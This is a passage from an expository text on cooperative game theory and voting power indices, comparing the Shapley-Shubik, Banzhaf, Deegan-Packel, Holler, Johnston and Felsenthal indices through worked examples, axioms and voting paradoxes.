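How far the total can differ from v(N) depends on how concentrated the distribution is. If its density never exceeds c, the payoffs in a monotonic game never add up to more than c × v(N). The Banzhaf value has no such limit, because its distribution puts all its weight at one point. In a committee of 1,001 equal members under majority rule, the absolute Banzhaf indices add up to about 25, and the total grows with the square root of the number of members. Dubey and colleagues prove that the semivalues with a bounded density are exactly the continuous ones, which roughly means that a small change in a game cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in the payoffs, however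 many players there are.

The Banzhaf value has a product rule for two-level elections because it uses slopes only at the midpoint, and Owen derived the rule from those slopes. If yes and no are equally likely to win in each constituency, the delegates are at their midpoint too, and the chain rule multiplies the slope in the constituency by the slope in the delegates' vote. The Shapley value averages slopes evenly along the whole diagonal, and that even spread is not preserved from citizens to delegates. If three citizens each independently vote yes with probability t and decide by majority, their delegate votes yes with probability 3t² − 2t³, which is unevenly spread when t is evenly spread.

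### When each player has their own expectations

Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, dropped symmetry as well. For simple games, he required a player's value to lie between 0 and 1 and to equal the player's stand-alone worth if the player is a dummy. He also required the value to be a sum of amounts, one for each coalition, that depend only on whether that coalition wins or loses. The values that meet these conditions are exactly the probabilistic values, which give each player their expected marginal contribution to a coalition of the other players, drawn from some probability distribution for that player.

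The reason is that null players must get 0. For this to hold in every game where player i is a null player, the coefficient on the worth of each coalition with i must be the negative of the coefficient on the worth of the same coalition without i. So i's value depends only on the differences that i makes to the worth of coalitions. The weights on these differences cannot be negative, and they add up to 1 because a dictator gets 1.

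Weber interprets the weights as personal beliefs. Coalitions grow gradually, and at some point one of them invites player i to join. A coalition's weight is the probability player i assigns to that coalition being the one that invites them.

Without symmetry, players' beliefs may contradict one another. In the glove game, each right-glove owner may be sure of joining player 1 before the other does, while player 1 may be sure of joining someone who already has a right glove. All three then value their position at 1, for a total of 3. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, showed which rules each of Shapley's axioms removes from this family. Symmetry makes the weights depend only on a coalition's size. Efficiency alone leaves the rules that average over orders of arrival, where some orders can be more likely than others, as in the weighted Shapley values. The Shapley value is the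 only rule in the family that satisfies both axioms.

In Weber's version of the theorem on semivalues, the player under study arrives at a moment drawn from the distribution of t, and all the other players arrive at random moments between 0 and 1. Under the Banzhaf value, each player therefore expects to arrive exactly halfway through, while believing that everyone else arrives at random. These beliefs cannot all be right, and Weber compares summing the resulting values, as the normalised index does, to "adding apples and oranges". He argues that only the Shapley-Shubik index should measure power in weighted voting.

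Weber's objection depends on the story about arrivals. If all voters toss fair coins at the same time, every absolute Banzhaf index is a correct probability within one consistent model, and the indices need not add up to 1. The objection is therefore much stronger against the normalised index, or against using the Banzhaf value to divide a prize, than against the absolute index.

### Voters who lean together

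In politics, t can stand for a proposal's popularity, as it does in Straffin's model of the Shapley-Shubik index, where all voters share one random probability of voting yes. Napel contrasts this homogeneity assumption with Straffin's independence assumption, under which each voter has a separate probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The independence assumption gives the Banzhaf index.

The independence model gives the same index as tossing fair coins, because each voter says yes half the time on average and the voters' leanings are independent of one another. Any other independent leanings would give the same index if each averaged 1/2.

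The practical difference is how often voters agree. Two voters with a shared leaning vote the same way two-thirds of the time, and two with separate leanings do so half the time. Straffin also considered mixed cases, in which only some voters share a leaning. For example, members 1 and 2 of a three-member committee that decides by majority might share a leaning while member 3 has a separate one. Member 3 is decisive only when the other two disagree, which happens a third of the time. Members 1 and 2 are each decisive half the time. Sharing a leaning helps them relative to member 3 because they disagree less often, which gives member 3 fewer chances to decide the vote.

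The choice of model can even change which of two voters ranks higher. Napel gives an example, also due to Straffin, that one can picture as a bill needing approval from two chambers. The first chamber has four members, any two of whom can approve the bill. The second has a chair with two votes and three other members with one vote each, and approval requires three votes.

| | Member of the first chamber | Ordinary member of the second chamber |
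|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf index | 12/64 | 11/64 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 39/420 | 44/420 |

The first chamber approves bills easily, so one more supporter there is most useful when a bill is fairly unpopular. Its members have the higher slope when t is below about 0.57, and the second chamber's ordinary members have the higher slope above that. The Banzhaf index uses only the slope at t = 1/2, while the Shapley-Shubik index averages the slope over all values of t, so the two indices rank these members in opposite orders. In a weighted voting game, both indices always rank voters in the same order.

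### What a position is worth to someone who might hold it

Shapley introduced his value as a way for a player to evaluate the prospect of playing a game. *The expected utility of playing a game* (2009) addresses a question that came up in teaching, which is what comparisons one can meaningfully make with the value if it is a utility. A utility function represents one person's preferences. On this reading, the glove game's values (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) measure how much a single person prefers being player 1 to being player 2, and people with different preferences would have different numbers.

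Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, identified the preferences that lead to the Shapley value, which are neutral to both ordinary and strategic risk. Someone neutral to ordinary risk is indifferent between tossing a coin to choose which of two games to play and playing a single game with their average worths. Strategic risk comes from not knowing how the bargaining will turn out. Someone neutral to it values a place in a k-player unanimity game the same as receiving 1/k for certain.

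A person who dislikes bargaining would accept a sure amount below 1/k to avoid it. If this amount is 1/2 with two players, 1/4 with three and 1/8 with four, the person's utility is the Banzhaf value. These amounts are the numbers a_k from the proof above, so a distribution over t can also describe an attitude to strategic risk.

On this reading, the Banzhaf value represents the preferences of someone who dislikes bargaining more, yet in the glove game it is, oddly, higher than the Shapley value for all three positions. This follows from neutrality to ordinary risk. A fair coin toss between the glove game and the three-player unanimity game has the same average worths as a toss between the two-player unanimity games u_12 and u_13, so the two tosses must be equally good. Someone who likes the three-player unanimity game less, and the two-player games just as much, must therefore like the glove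 game more. A real person who dreads haggling would probably not feel this way about a market, so one list of sure amounts is a rather crude description of strategic risk.

Kargin (2003), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, measured the risk directly, as the variance of a player's marginal contribution over random orders. In one of his examples, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 0, 3 and 6 alone, the pairs 12, 13 and 23 earn 24, 21 and 18, and all three together earn 60. Each player's Shapley value is 20, but the variances are 299, 230 and 155. Depending on the order, player 1 adds between 0 and 42, and player 3 between 6 and 36. Only a player who is neutral to strategic risk would be indifferent between the three positions.

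In Kargin's large market for two goods, the variance shrinks towards zero as traders join, because nearly every large random group has the same mix as the whole market. In a majority vote over a prize equal to the number of voters, each voter's value stays at 1, but the variance grows roughly in step with the number of voters because each voter has a tiny chance of being pivotal for a very large prize. The Shapley value therefore predicts a trader's contribution fairly reliably but a voter's very poorly.

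### One bloc among many small voters

The two values differ most when one large voter faces a crowd. Suppose a bloc holds a share w of the votes, with w below 1/2, very many small voters share the rest equally, and a simple majority decides. If each small voter says yes with probability t, their yes votes come to almost exactly t(1 − w) of the total. The bloc is decisive when this is less than 1/2 but would exceed 1/2 with w added, which means

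(1/2 − w)/(1 − w) < t < (1/2)/(1 − w).

This interval has width w/(1 − w) and is centred on 1/2. The Shapley-Shubik index treats every t as equally likely, so it tends to the interval's width. The Banzhaf index uses only t = 1/2, so the absolute index tends to 1, however small the bloc is. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* was the first thorough study of this limit for the Banzhaf index and noted "striking differences" from the Shapley-Shubik index.

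A bloc with 40% of the votes has a Shapley-Shubik index of two-thirds in the limit and a Banzhaf index of 1. For a bloc with 1%, the gap is about a hundredfold, but it takes a large crowd to produce it:

| Number of small voters | Shapley-Shubik index of a 1% bloc | Absolute Banzhaf index of a 1% bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | almost 100% |

With 100 small voters, the bloc is hardly bigger than any one of them and is decisive about as rarely. With a million, their coin tosses largely cancel out, so the share in favour is nearly always within 0.2 percentage points of one half and the bloc's 1% decides the vote.

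This is a strong assumption about a million people. The 1% bloc is decisive only for t between about 49.5% and 50.5%, so if each small voter instead says yes with probability 51%, the bloc's chance of being decisive tends to 0. The 40% bloc is decisive for any t between 1/6 and 5/6, so for such a large bloc the Banzhaf limit requires only that the small voters are not overwhelmingly on one side.

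The Shapley-Shubik limit rests on the opposite assumption, that the small voters move together and every level of support is equally likely. More than 90% of them would then be on the same side in a fifth of all votes. Other semivalues lie in between. If t has the density 6t(1 − t), which makes close votes more likely but not certain, the 40% bloc has an index of 23/27, or about 85%, and a very small bloc has an index of about one and a half times its share of the votes. In general, for any continuous density, a small bloc's index is close to its vote share multiplied by the density at 1/2. The index therefore depends on how often votes are close, which evidence such as records of shareholder meetings could help answer.

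The Banzhaf index behaves more conventionally when there is no large bloc. Napel reports limit theorems for voting bodies that grow by adding voters of a few fixed types, so that each voter's share becomes negligible. The ratio between two voters' indices then approaches the ratio between their votes. This holds for the Shapley-Shubik index at any quota short of unanimity, while the theorem for the Banzhaf index assumes a simple majority.

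Some condition on how the voting body grows is necessary. If one voter has one vote and all the others have two, the single vote is useless when the total number of voters is even, and as good as two votes when it is odd. As voters are added, the ratio of the first voter's index to any other voter's alternates between 0 and 1, so it does not converge to 1/2, the ratio of their votes.

### Several blocs and a sudden drop

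With several blocs, the small voters still in effect add a fixed number of votes in favour. Weber showed that, under the Banzhaf value, one can remove the small voters, lower the quota by half of their votes and calculate the blocs' absolute indices in the remaining game. If some group of blocs has exactly the reduced quota, the limit is the average of the indices calculated with that group winning and with it losing.

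This special case causes trouble for the normalised index. In Weber's example, three blocs have about 40, 30 and 20 of 100 votes, small voters have about 10, and the quota is 55. The small voters' half brings about 5 votes, so the second and third blocs can win without the first if their 50 votes are enough to make up the difference. Weber moved a tiny number of votes between the largest bloc and the small voters:

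| Largest bloc's votes | Normalised Banzhaf indices of the three blocs | Absolute Banzhaf indices |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly below 40 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Exactly 40 | 0, 0, 0 | 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 |
| Slightly above 40 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

At exactly 40, the small voters are sometimes evenly split on a vote they can decide. Each has only a small chance of being decisive, but the sum of these chances grows without limit, so the blocs' normalised indices tend to 0. The largest bloc could then raise its normalised index from 0 to 1/3 by giving votes away. The Shapley-Shubik indices of the three blocs are close to 3/8, 1/4 and 1/4 in all three rows, because a tiny change in the votes only slightly shifts the values of t at which each bloc is decisive.

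Shapley and Shubik's two shareholders with 40% each are always in this special position. With 1,000 small investors, the small investors together have about 93% of the normalised Banzhaf power but only about half of the Shapley-Shubik power. Suppose one large owner buys another 1% from the small investors, and the number of small investors grows without limit. The buyer's normalised Banzhaf index then tends to 1 and everyone else's to 0, while the buyer's Shapley-Shubik index only rises from 25% to about 28% and the other large owner's falls from 25% to about 22%.

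The absolute index does not drop to zero, but it also jumps, from 1/2 to 3/4 for the largest bloc in Weber's example. The jumps come from treating the crowd's vote as known almost exactly. They disappear with any continuous density for t, so they are a reason to doubt fair coin tosses as a model of large electorates. They do not justify Weber's preference for the Shapley value over every other semivalue.

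## Indices based on minimal winning coalitions: Deegan-Packel, Holler and Johnston

The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices give voters credit for joining coalitions that hard bargainers would probably never form. In the council [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], A has a swing when it joins B, C and D. But A and B together have 55 votes, so they have no reason to share anything with C or D. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker generalized this as the size principle, which holds that winners with a fixed prize to divide avoid partners they do not need.

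Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, describes how bargaining leads to minimal winning coalitions. If a coalition can win without one of its members, the others will agree to promise that member nothing, so the member has no reason to vote with them. This continues until every remaining member is necessary, which makes the coalition a minimal winning one.

The practice of counting only minimal winning coalitions predates the modern indices. Luther Martin, the delegate who worried about the large states in 1787, made a crude attempt to measure voting power in a 1788 pamphlet. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that he implicitly measured a voter's power by the number of minimal winning coalitions the voter belongs to.

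### Equal chances and equal shares

Deegan and Packel (1978), in *A new index of power for simple n-person games*, built an index on three assumptions:

1. Only minimal winning coalitions form.
2. Each of them is equally likely to form.
3. The members of the winning coalition share the prize equally.

A voter's index is the share that the voter can expect:

DP_i = (1/m) × the sum over all minimal winning coalitions S containing i of 1/|S|,

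where m is the number of minimal winning coalitions. The council has five: AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE. A gets 1/2 in the first and 1/3 in each of the next three, so its index is (1/2 + 1)/5 = 3/10. B gets (1/2 + 1/4)/5 = 3/20, and C, D and E get (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4)/5 = 11/60 each.

The axioms differ from those of the Shapley-Shubik index in only one place. Efficiency, symmetry and the null player property stay the same, and a merging axiom replaces the transfer axiom. Jané Ballarín (2023), in *A new Deegan-Packel inspired power index in games with restricted cooperation*, states it for pairs of mergeable games. Two simple games v and w are mergeable if no minimal winning coalition of either game contains or equals one of the other. The combined game v ∨ w, where winning in either game is enough, then has the minimal winning coalitions of both. The axiom is

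f(v ∨ w) = [m(v) × f(v) + m(w) × f(w)] / [m(v) + m(w)],

where m(v) and m(w) count the minimal winning coalitions of the two games.

The glove game combines u_12 and u_13, which each have one minimal winning coalition. Its index is therefore the unweighted average of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), which is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Under the transfer axiom, it would be (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

Uniqueness follows by induction on the number of minimal winning coalitions. A game with a single minimal winning coalition T is the unanimity game u_T, and the three shared axioms give each member of T 1/|T|, as in the proof for the Shapley value. Now suppose the axioms fix the index for all games with fewer than r minimal winning coalitions, and take a game with r of them. Splitting off one coalition T leaves a game with r − 1, so the axioms already fix the index of both this game and u_T. The two are mergeable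 because no minimal winning coalition contains another, so the merging axiom fixes the index of the original game. Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro give this argument in a more general setting in *Power Indices and Minimal Winning Coalitions in Simple Games*.

The proof is neat, but the merging axiom is a weak argument for the index. It averages two games in proportion to their numbers of minimal winning coalitions, which makes sense only if one already believes that all such coalitions are equally likely. Dubey and Shapley's axiom on the total number of swings has the same fault. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues also characterise the index with a monotonicity condition in place of merging.

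Equal likelihood is the most doubtful of the three assumptions. Packel and Deegan (1980) relaxed it in *An axiomated family of power indices for simple n-person games* by letting a coalition's chance of forming depend on its size. If a coalition with s members has relative chance g(s), voter i's index is the sum of g(|S|)/|S| over the minimal winning coalitions S that contain i, divided by the sum of g(|S|) over all minimal winning coalitions. The merging axiom then weights each game by this second sum instead of by its number of minimal winning coalitions.

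### A prize that nobody has to divide

In Manfred Holler's public good index, also called the Holler-Packel index, the prize is a public good, like clean air, which all members of the winning coalition enjoy in full instead of dividing it. A voter's power then depends only on how many minimal winning coalitions the voter belongs to. The index divides this number by the total for all voters. In the council, A belongs to four minimal winning coalitions, B to two, and C, D and E to three each. These add up to 15, so the index is (4/15, 2/15, 3/15, 3/15, 3/15).

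Again only the merging axiom changes. The weight of each game is now the sum of the sizes of its minimal winning coalitions. Suppose we merge two games, one with AB as its only minimal winning coalition and the other with ACD. Deegan and Packel's axiom weights the games equally, which gives players A, B, C, D and E the values (5/12, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6, 0). Holler's weights them 2/5 and 3/5, which gives (2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0). Mekuko and Moyouwou (2021), in *Axiomatizing the Public Good Index via merging and new arrival properties*, replace this axiom, anonymity and the null player property with two new axioms based on mergers and new arrivals.

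Machover finds the rationale for the index incoherent. If sharing the prize burdens no one and one person's enjoyment does not reduce another's, the members have nothing to bargain about and no reason to keep anyone out. Holler holds that larger coalitions do form, but through luck or ideology, and that a measure of power should ignore them. Machover replies with the game [4; 3, 2, 1, 1]. If the first three voters happen to form a coalition, it contains two minimal winning coalitions, the first voter with the second and the first voter with the third. The rationale does not determine which pair should enjoy the prize.

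Freixas and Pons (2019), in *A probabilistic unified approach for power indices in simple games*, show that Holler's numbers also arise if members do divide the prize equally and each minimal winning coalition forms with probability proportional to its size. BCDE is then twice as likely to form as AB. The assumption about size is strange for anyone who starts from Riker, since larger coalitions leave less for each member and are presumably harder to put together.

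### Extending the idea to all games

Deegan and Packel generalised their index and its axioms to games in which coalitions can have any worth, as an analogue of the Shapley value. Holler and Xiaoguang Li did the same for the public good index in 1995. *The Potential of the Holler-Packel Value and Index* (Haradau and Napel, 2007) describes their extension, which uses the coalitions in which every member makes a positive marginal contribution and credits each member with the coalition's full worth.

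In the joint venture, 12, 13 and 123 are such coalitions, with worths of 2, 1 and 4. Firm 1 therefore gets 7, firm 2 gets 6 and firm 3 gets 5. These add up to 18, but the firms earn only 4 together, so the numbers make sense only for something that people can share without dividing it. If the three coalitions were instead equally likely and each divided its worth equally among its members, the firms could expect 17/18, 7/9 and 11/18. These add up to 7/3, the average worth of the three coalitions.

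Haradau and Napel proved that Holler's unnormalised value has a potential, like the Shapley and Banzhaf values. In a simple game, the potential is the number of minimal winning coalitions. The council has five such coalitions, and three remain if B leaves, so B's value is 2. Because the value has a potential, contributions are also balanced. For example, B and C each lose one coalition, BCDE, if the other leaves.

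This value is nevertheless not an average of marginal contributions with fixed weights. When a voter gains votes, its marginal contribution to any given coalition of the others never falls, so such an average never falls either, but Holler's count can. In [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], each single-vote member belongs to three minimal winning coalitions. If one of these members gets a second vote, the game becomes the council, and that member becomes B, which belongs to only two.

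### Credit for the critical members

The geographer Ron Johnston published his index in 1978, the same year as Deegan and Packel. He kept their equal division but let larger coalitions back in. A member is critical if the coalition would lose without that member. Johnston's index treats all winning coalitions with at least one critical member as equally likely, and splits the credit for each one equally among its critical members:

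J_i = (1/k) × the sum over all winning coalitions S in which i is critical of 1/c(S),

where c(S) is the number of critical members of S and k is the number of winning coalitions that have any. The council has twelve:

| Winning coalitions | Critical members | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|
| AB, ABC, ABD, ABE | A and B | 1/2 |
| ACD, ACE, ADE | All three | 1/3 |
| BCDE | All four | 1/4 |
| ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE | A | 1 |
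| ABCDE | None | – |

A's credits add up to 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, so its index is 7/12. B's credits add up to 9/4 and each small voter's to 11/12, so B's index is 3/16 and each small voter's is 11/144.

The Johnston index violates the merging axiom because combining two games can change which players are critical. In u_12, players 1 and 2 are both critical to the coalition 123, but in the glove game only player 1 is, because either right glove will do. The Johnston index of the glove game is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), while merging would require (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The merging axiom can be replaced by the condition that the index is the average, over all coalitions with critical members, of the index in the unanimity game of those critical members. With the three shared axioms, this condition gives Johnston's formula immediately, but it does little more than restate the formula in words. *Deegan-Packel & Johnston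 spatial power indices and characterizations* (Soh Voutsa, 2020) builds on axioms for both indices that Lorenzo-Freire and colleagues published in 2007.

Machover calls the index a hybrid that turned a good measure of influence into a bad measure of prize shares. The council example supports this criticism. In ABCD, A gets all the credit, but B could get half by forming AB with A instead. It is hard to see why people dividing a prize would form ABCD as often as AB. The index has no obvious meaning as a measure of influence either, since a voter who can change the outcome can do so whether or not others could too.

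### Five indices and one reversed order

| Voter | Votes | Shapley-Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Deegan-Packel | Holler | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 9/20 (45.0%) | 11/25 (44.0%) | 3/10 (30.0%) | 4/15 (26.7%) | 7/12 (58.3%) |
| B | 20 | 1/5 (20.0%) | 1/5 (20.0%) | 3/20 (15.0%) | 2/15 (13.3%) | 3/16 (18.8%) |
| C, D or E | 15 | 7/60 (11.7%) | 3/25 (12.0%) | 11/60 (18.3%) | 3/15 (20.0%) | 11/144 (7.6%) |

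A's index ranges from 27% to 58% across the five columns, even though they all describe the same voting rule and add up to 1. More seriously, the Deegan-Packel and Holler indices place B below C, who has fewer votes. Both indices therefore violate local monotonicity, the requirement that a voter with more votes never gets a lower index.

This happens because B has more votes than C. C belongs to the minimal winning coalitions ACD and ACE. Replacing C with B gives ABD and ABE, which also win but aren't minimal, because A and B can win without a third member. Removing that member leaves AB in both cases, so B has only one minimal winning coalition with A, while C has two.

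Johnston's index avoids the reversal. If C is critical to a coalition that doesn't include B, replacing C with B gives a coalition in which B is critical and which has no more critical members than the original, so B's share is at least as large as C's was. Freixas and Pons use this kind of argument for a related index, and report that Johnston's index ranks players exactly as the Banzhaf index does in every weighted voting game.

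### Does the reversal disqualify an index?

Felsenthal and Machover argued in 1995 that "any reasonable power index" must be locally monotonic, since a larger voter can contribute at least as much as a smaller one. In their 1998 book they called violations pathological and concluded that an index with this defect is not a valid measure of power. Holler (2011) quotes both judgments in *Pathology or Revelation?* and recalls that the violation made him question the validity of his own index when he first applied it, to the Finnish parliament in 1978.

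He has since offered several defences. One is that people compute power indices because votes are a poor guide to power, so it is odd to test an index against votes. This fails to answer the objection, which does not depend on the number of votes. The list of winning coalitions is enough to show that B can replace C in any winning coalition that includes C but not B, and that C cannot always replace B. *The cost of getting local monotonicity* calls the corresponding requirement dominance and notes that it implies local monotonicity.

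A better defence is that large voters can be unwelcome partners. In the game [51; 45, 20, 20, 15], the two voters with 20 votes need one more partner. If the largest voter joins them, neither of the two is critical any more, but if the smallest joins, all three are. The two may well prefer the smallest. Likewise, in the council, A and C need one more member, and C would rather have D than B, who would make C unnecessary. This effect is real, and counting swings doesn't show it. But A's preference matters too. If members share equally, A gets 1/2 with B and only 1/3 with C and D, and AB is also the best coalition for B. C's preference for D is a poor reason to rank B below C when A and B would both rather do without C.

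Holler also suggests that a reversal can serve as a warning. He and Stefan Napel argued that it is a sign of a flaw in the voting rule, either that two opposing groups can both win or that neither can. The council has the second flaw, because A and C can tie 50 to 50 with the rest. Holler conjectured that the reversal never occurs in games with fewer than six voters and neither flaw, and wondered whether the same might be true with more voters.

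The conjecture holds for up to five voters. Apart from renaming voters and adding null players, only seven such games exist, and none has a reversal. But it fails for six voters. Adding a sixth member with one vote to the council's shorter form gives [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1]. There are nine votes, so exactly one side always has at least five. The minimal winning coalitions are AB, A with any two of the four small voters, and B with any three of them. A belongs to seven of these, B to five and each small voter to six. B again ranks below the small voters, under the Deegan-Packel index as well, so a reversal can occur even when nothing is wrong with the rule.

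### Who polluted the lake?

The most interesting defence of Holler's index is that it measures causal responsibility. On one account of causation, an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of acts that together suffice for the result. Counting such sets gives Holler's index if the sets must be minimal, and the Banzhaf index if they may also contain unnecessary acts.

Holler discusses an example from Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees in which five people have all discharged pollutants into a lake. Person 1's discharge is enough to pollute the lake, and so are the discharges of any three of the other four people. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore person 1 alone and the four groups of three. Holler's index gives person 1 a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13. Braham and van Hees found this questionable, because person 1 can do everything the others can do and can also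 pollute the lake alone. The normalised Banzhaf index gives person 1 a share of 11/23 and each of the others 3/23.

Holler responds by asking who could have kept the lake clean. That would have required person 1 and any two of the other four, so there are six minimal sets. The shares become 1/3 for person 1 and 1/6 for each of the others, which looks far more sensible. The Banzhaf shares are the same for either question.

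Asking who can block a bill, rather than who can pass one, also helps in the council. Packel and Deegan defined a second family of indices based on minimal blocking coalitions, which can stop a bill but could not if any member left. In this case they are AB, AC, AD, AE, BCD, BCE and BDE. A and B each belong to four and the small voters each belong to three, so B again ranks above C. With the sixth member added, however, any group that can block a bill can also pass one. The minimal blocking coalitions are then the same as the minimal winning coalitions, and B remains below the small voters.

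Responsibility for causing harm can reasonably differ from responsibility for failing to prevent it. But that distinction is not nearly enough to justify a method that gives the person who could pollute the lake single-handedly only a third as much blame as each of the others. Holler leaves open which index should measure causation, and suggests that his own might serve as an indicator of unusual games if people reject it as a measure. Napel takes a similar view of both indices, since the reversals occur in only a few games and may point to something interesting about them. Using the indices this way is reasonable, but it doesn't justify reporting that B has 13% of the power.

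One could also take a weighted average of Holler's index and the normalised Banzhaf index. In the council, this gives B at least as high a value as C if the weight on Holler's index is at most 6/11. *The cost of getting local monotonicity* finds that mixtures that satisfy local monotonicity in general must be closer to the Banzhaf index than to Holler's.

### Changing which coalitions form

The reversal in the council depends on how likely AB is. In Packel and Deegan's family, B ranks at least level with C if AB is at least a third more likely to form than each three-member coalition. The rule for dividing the prize can stay the same:

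| Chance of a minimal winning coalition | Index | A | B | C, D or E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to its size | Holler | 26.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Equal | Deegan-Packel | 30.0% | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| Inversely proportional to its size | Freixas and Pons | 33.3% | 17.9% | 16.3% |
| Positive only for the smallest | Felsenthal | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

The last row shows the index Dan Felsenthal proposed in 2016. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, explain his reasoning with a game whose minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}. Player 2 belongs to both and would never choose to divide the prize among three when two are enough. Felsenthal therefore counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. This makes the index locally monotonic, because replacing a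 member with a voter who has more weight gives another winning coalition of the same size, which also counts.

If the winners share equally, this is the most consistent use of Riker's principle. But it gives C, D and E nothing, although each of them can change the result. It also gives A and B equal values, although A could replace B with any two of the small voters and would surely use that option to demand more than half. The assumption of equal division is therefore as doubtful as the assumption that coalitions are equally likely.

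Napel and Widgrén (2001), in *Inferior Players in Simple Games*, make this point with the glove game. Player 1 can tell either right-glove owner to accept almost nothing or be left out, and the core gives player 1 everything. The two right-glove owners together still get 1/3 under the Shapley-Shubik index, 2/5 under the normalised Banzhaf index, and 1/2 under the Deegan-Packel and Holler indices. The indices meant to describe hard bargaining are thus the furthest from its likely result. Napel and Widgrén call player i inferior if some player j is critical in every coalition in which i is critical, and in at least one in which i is not. They propose giving inferior players, such as the elected members of the UN Security Council, no power.

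Other researchers have kept equal division and narrowed the list of coalitions differently. The shift index of Alonso-Meijide and Freixas (2010) counts only minimal winning coalitions that would lose if any member were replaced by a strictly weaker outsider, and a related index applies equal likelihood and equal division to the same coalitions. All five of the council's minimal winning coalitions qualify, so both indices repeat the reversal. They can also create a reversal where the Deegan-Packel and Holler indices have none. In [7; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2], a game that Freixas and Pons describe without votes, the Deegan-Packel and Holler indices both give 6/27 to each larger voter and 5/27 to each smaller one, while the two shift-based indices give 3/18 and 4/18.

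In more recent work, Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues extend Felsenthal's index to voters who have formed alliances in advance. Their version applies the rule first to the alliances, treating each as a single player, and then within each alliance, to the smallest groups of members that its partners need to win. If C, D and E form an alliance in the council, any two of A, B and the alliance can win. A, B and the alliance get 1/3 each, so C, D and E rise from 0 to 1/9 each. They found that alliances considerably change the distribution of power in the International Monetary Fund under its March 2025 voting structure.

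Soh Voutsa modifies both the Deegan-Packel and Johnston indices so that coalitions are more likely when their members are ideologically close. Jané Ballarín drops the size principle. Each coalition has a stability value, which one can read as the probability that it holds together for a given period. A winning coalition counts if it is more stable than every smaller winning coalition inside it. Suppose A and B would stay together with probability 0.2 on their own, but with probability 0.5 if C joined as a go-between. Then ABC counts as well as AB, although A and B do not need C's votes. An extra partner in a real government may be worth keeping for this reason.

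## Tests by giving away votes, merging and adding a veto

Under the Deegan-Packel and Holler indices, a voter can rank below someone with fewer votes. Researchers call such results paradoxes of voting power, and some use them to test indices. They change a voting rule in a way that should help or hurt a particular voter, then check whether the index changes in that direction. Felsenthal and Machover argued in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power* (1995) that most of the known paradoxes were hardly paradoxical. They still counted ranking a voter below someone with fewer votes as a serious fault, and they added two tests, one on giving votes away and one on taking over another voter.

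### Surprises that are facts about voting

In the game [6; 6, 4, 1], the first voter is a dictator and the second is a null player. Suppose a reform changes the votes to [6; 4, 3, 4]. The second voter now has one vote fewer, but any two voters win, so its Shapley-Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices both rise from 0 to 1/3. Fischer and Schotter (1978), in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*, proved that this can happen in any voting body with enough voters. In their simulations it happened up to 30% of the time. The second voter gained because the first voter's loss of two votes and its dictatorship far outweighed the second's loss of one vote, so the rise is not a fault in either index.

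A voter can also gain when someone new joins. In [4; 3, 2, 2] any two voters win. If a fourth voter with one vote joins and a simple majority still decides, the game becomes [5; 3, 2, 2, 1]. The first voter's share of the votes falls from 3/7 to 3/8, but its Shapley-Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices rise from 1/3 to 5/12, and its absolute Banzhaf index rises from 1/2 to 5/8. This is because the two voters with two votes each could previously win without the first voter, but now they also need the newcomer to do so.

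*Power and size* (Brams and Affuso, 1976) found real cases of old members gaining power when new ones joined, in the US Electoral College and the Council of the European Community. Luxembourg gained from the enlargements of 1973, 1981 and 1995. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) attributes these gains mostly to blunders in allocating weights. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, the absolute Banzhaf index of every old member fell, but Ireland's normalised index rose because Ireland lost less than most.

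A third surprise is that a bloc can have less power than its members had in total. In the original EEC Council, the absolute Banzhaf indices of France, Germany and Belgium were 5/16, 5/16 and 3/16, which add up to 13/16. As a bloc they would have had 3/4. These numbers are probabilities of events that can happen together, so their sum is not the probability of anything. (For two voters the bloc's absolute index does equal the sum, which is the 2-efficiency property.)

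The sum is also a bad guide to whether a bloc is worth forming. If three members of a five-member committee with majority rule merge and settle the bloc's position by majority among themselves, each of them decides the outcome half the time, compared with 3/8 before. All three gain, even though the bloc's absolute index is lower than the total of their indices before the merger. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, show that, conversely, a bloc can have more power than its members had in total and still not benefit all of them.

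### Giving votes away

A voter who gives votes to another should not gain from the transfer if the quota and everyone else's votes stay the same. If the largest voter in [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] gives one vote to the second largest, the game becomes [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1].

| Index of the largest voter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 11/20 | 1/2 |
| Absolute Banzhaf | 9/16 | 1/2 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 9/19 | 1/2 |
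| Johnston | 19/36 | 1/2 |
| Deegan-Packel | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Holler | 1/3 | 1/2 |

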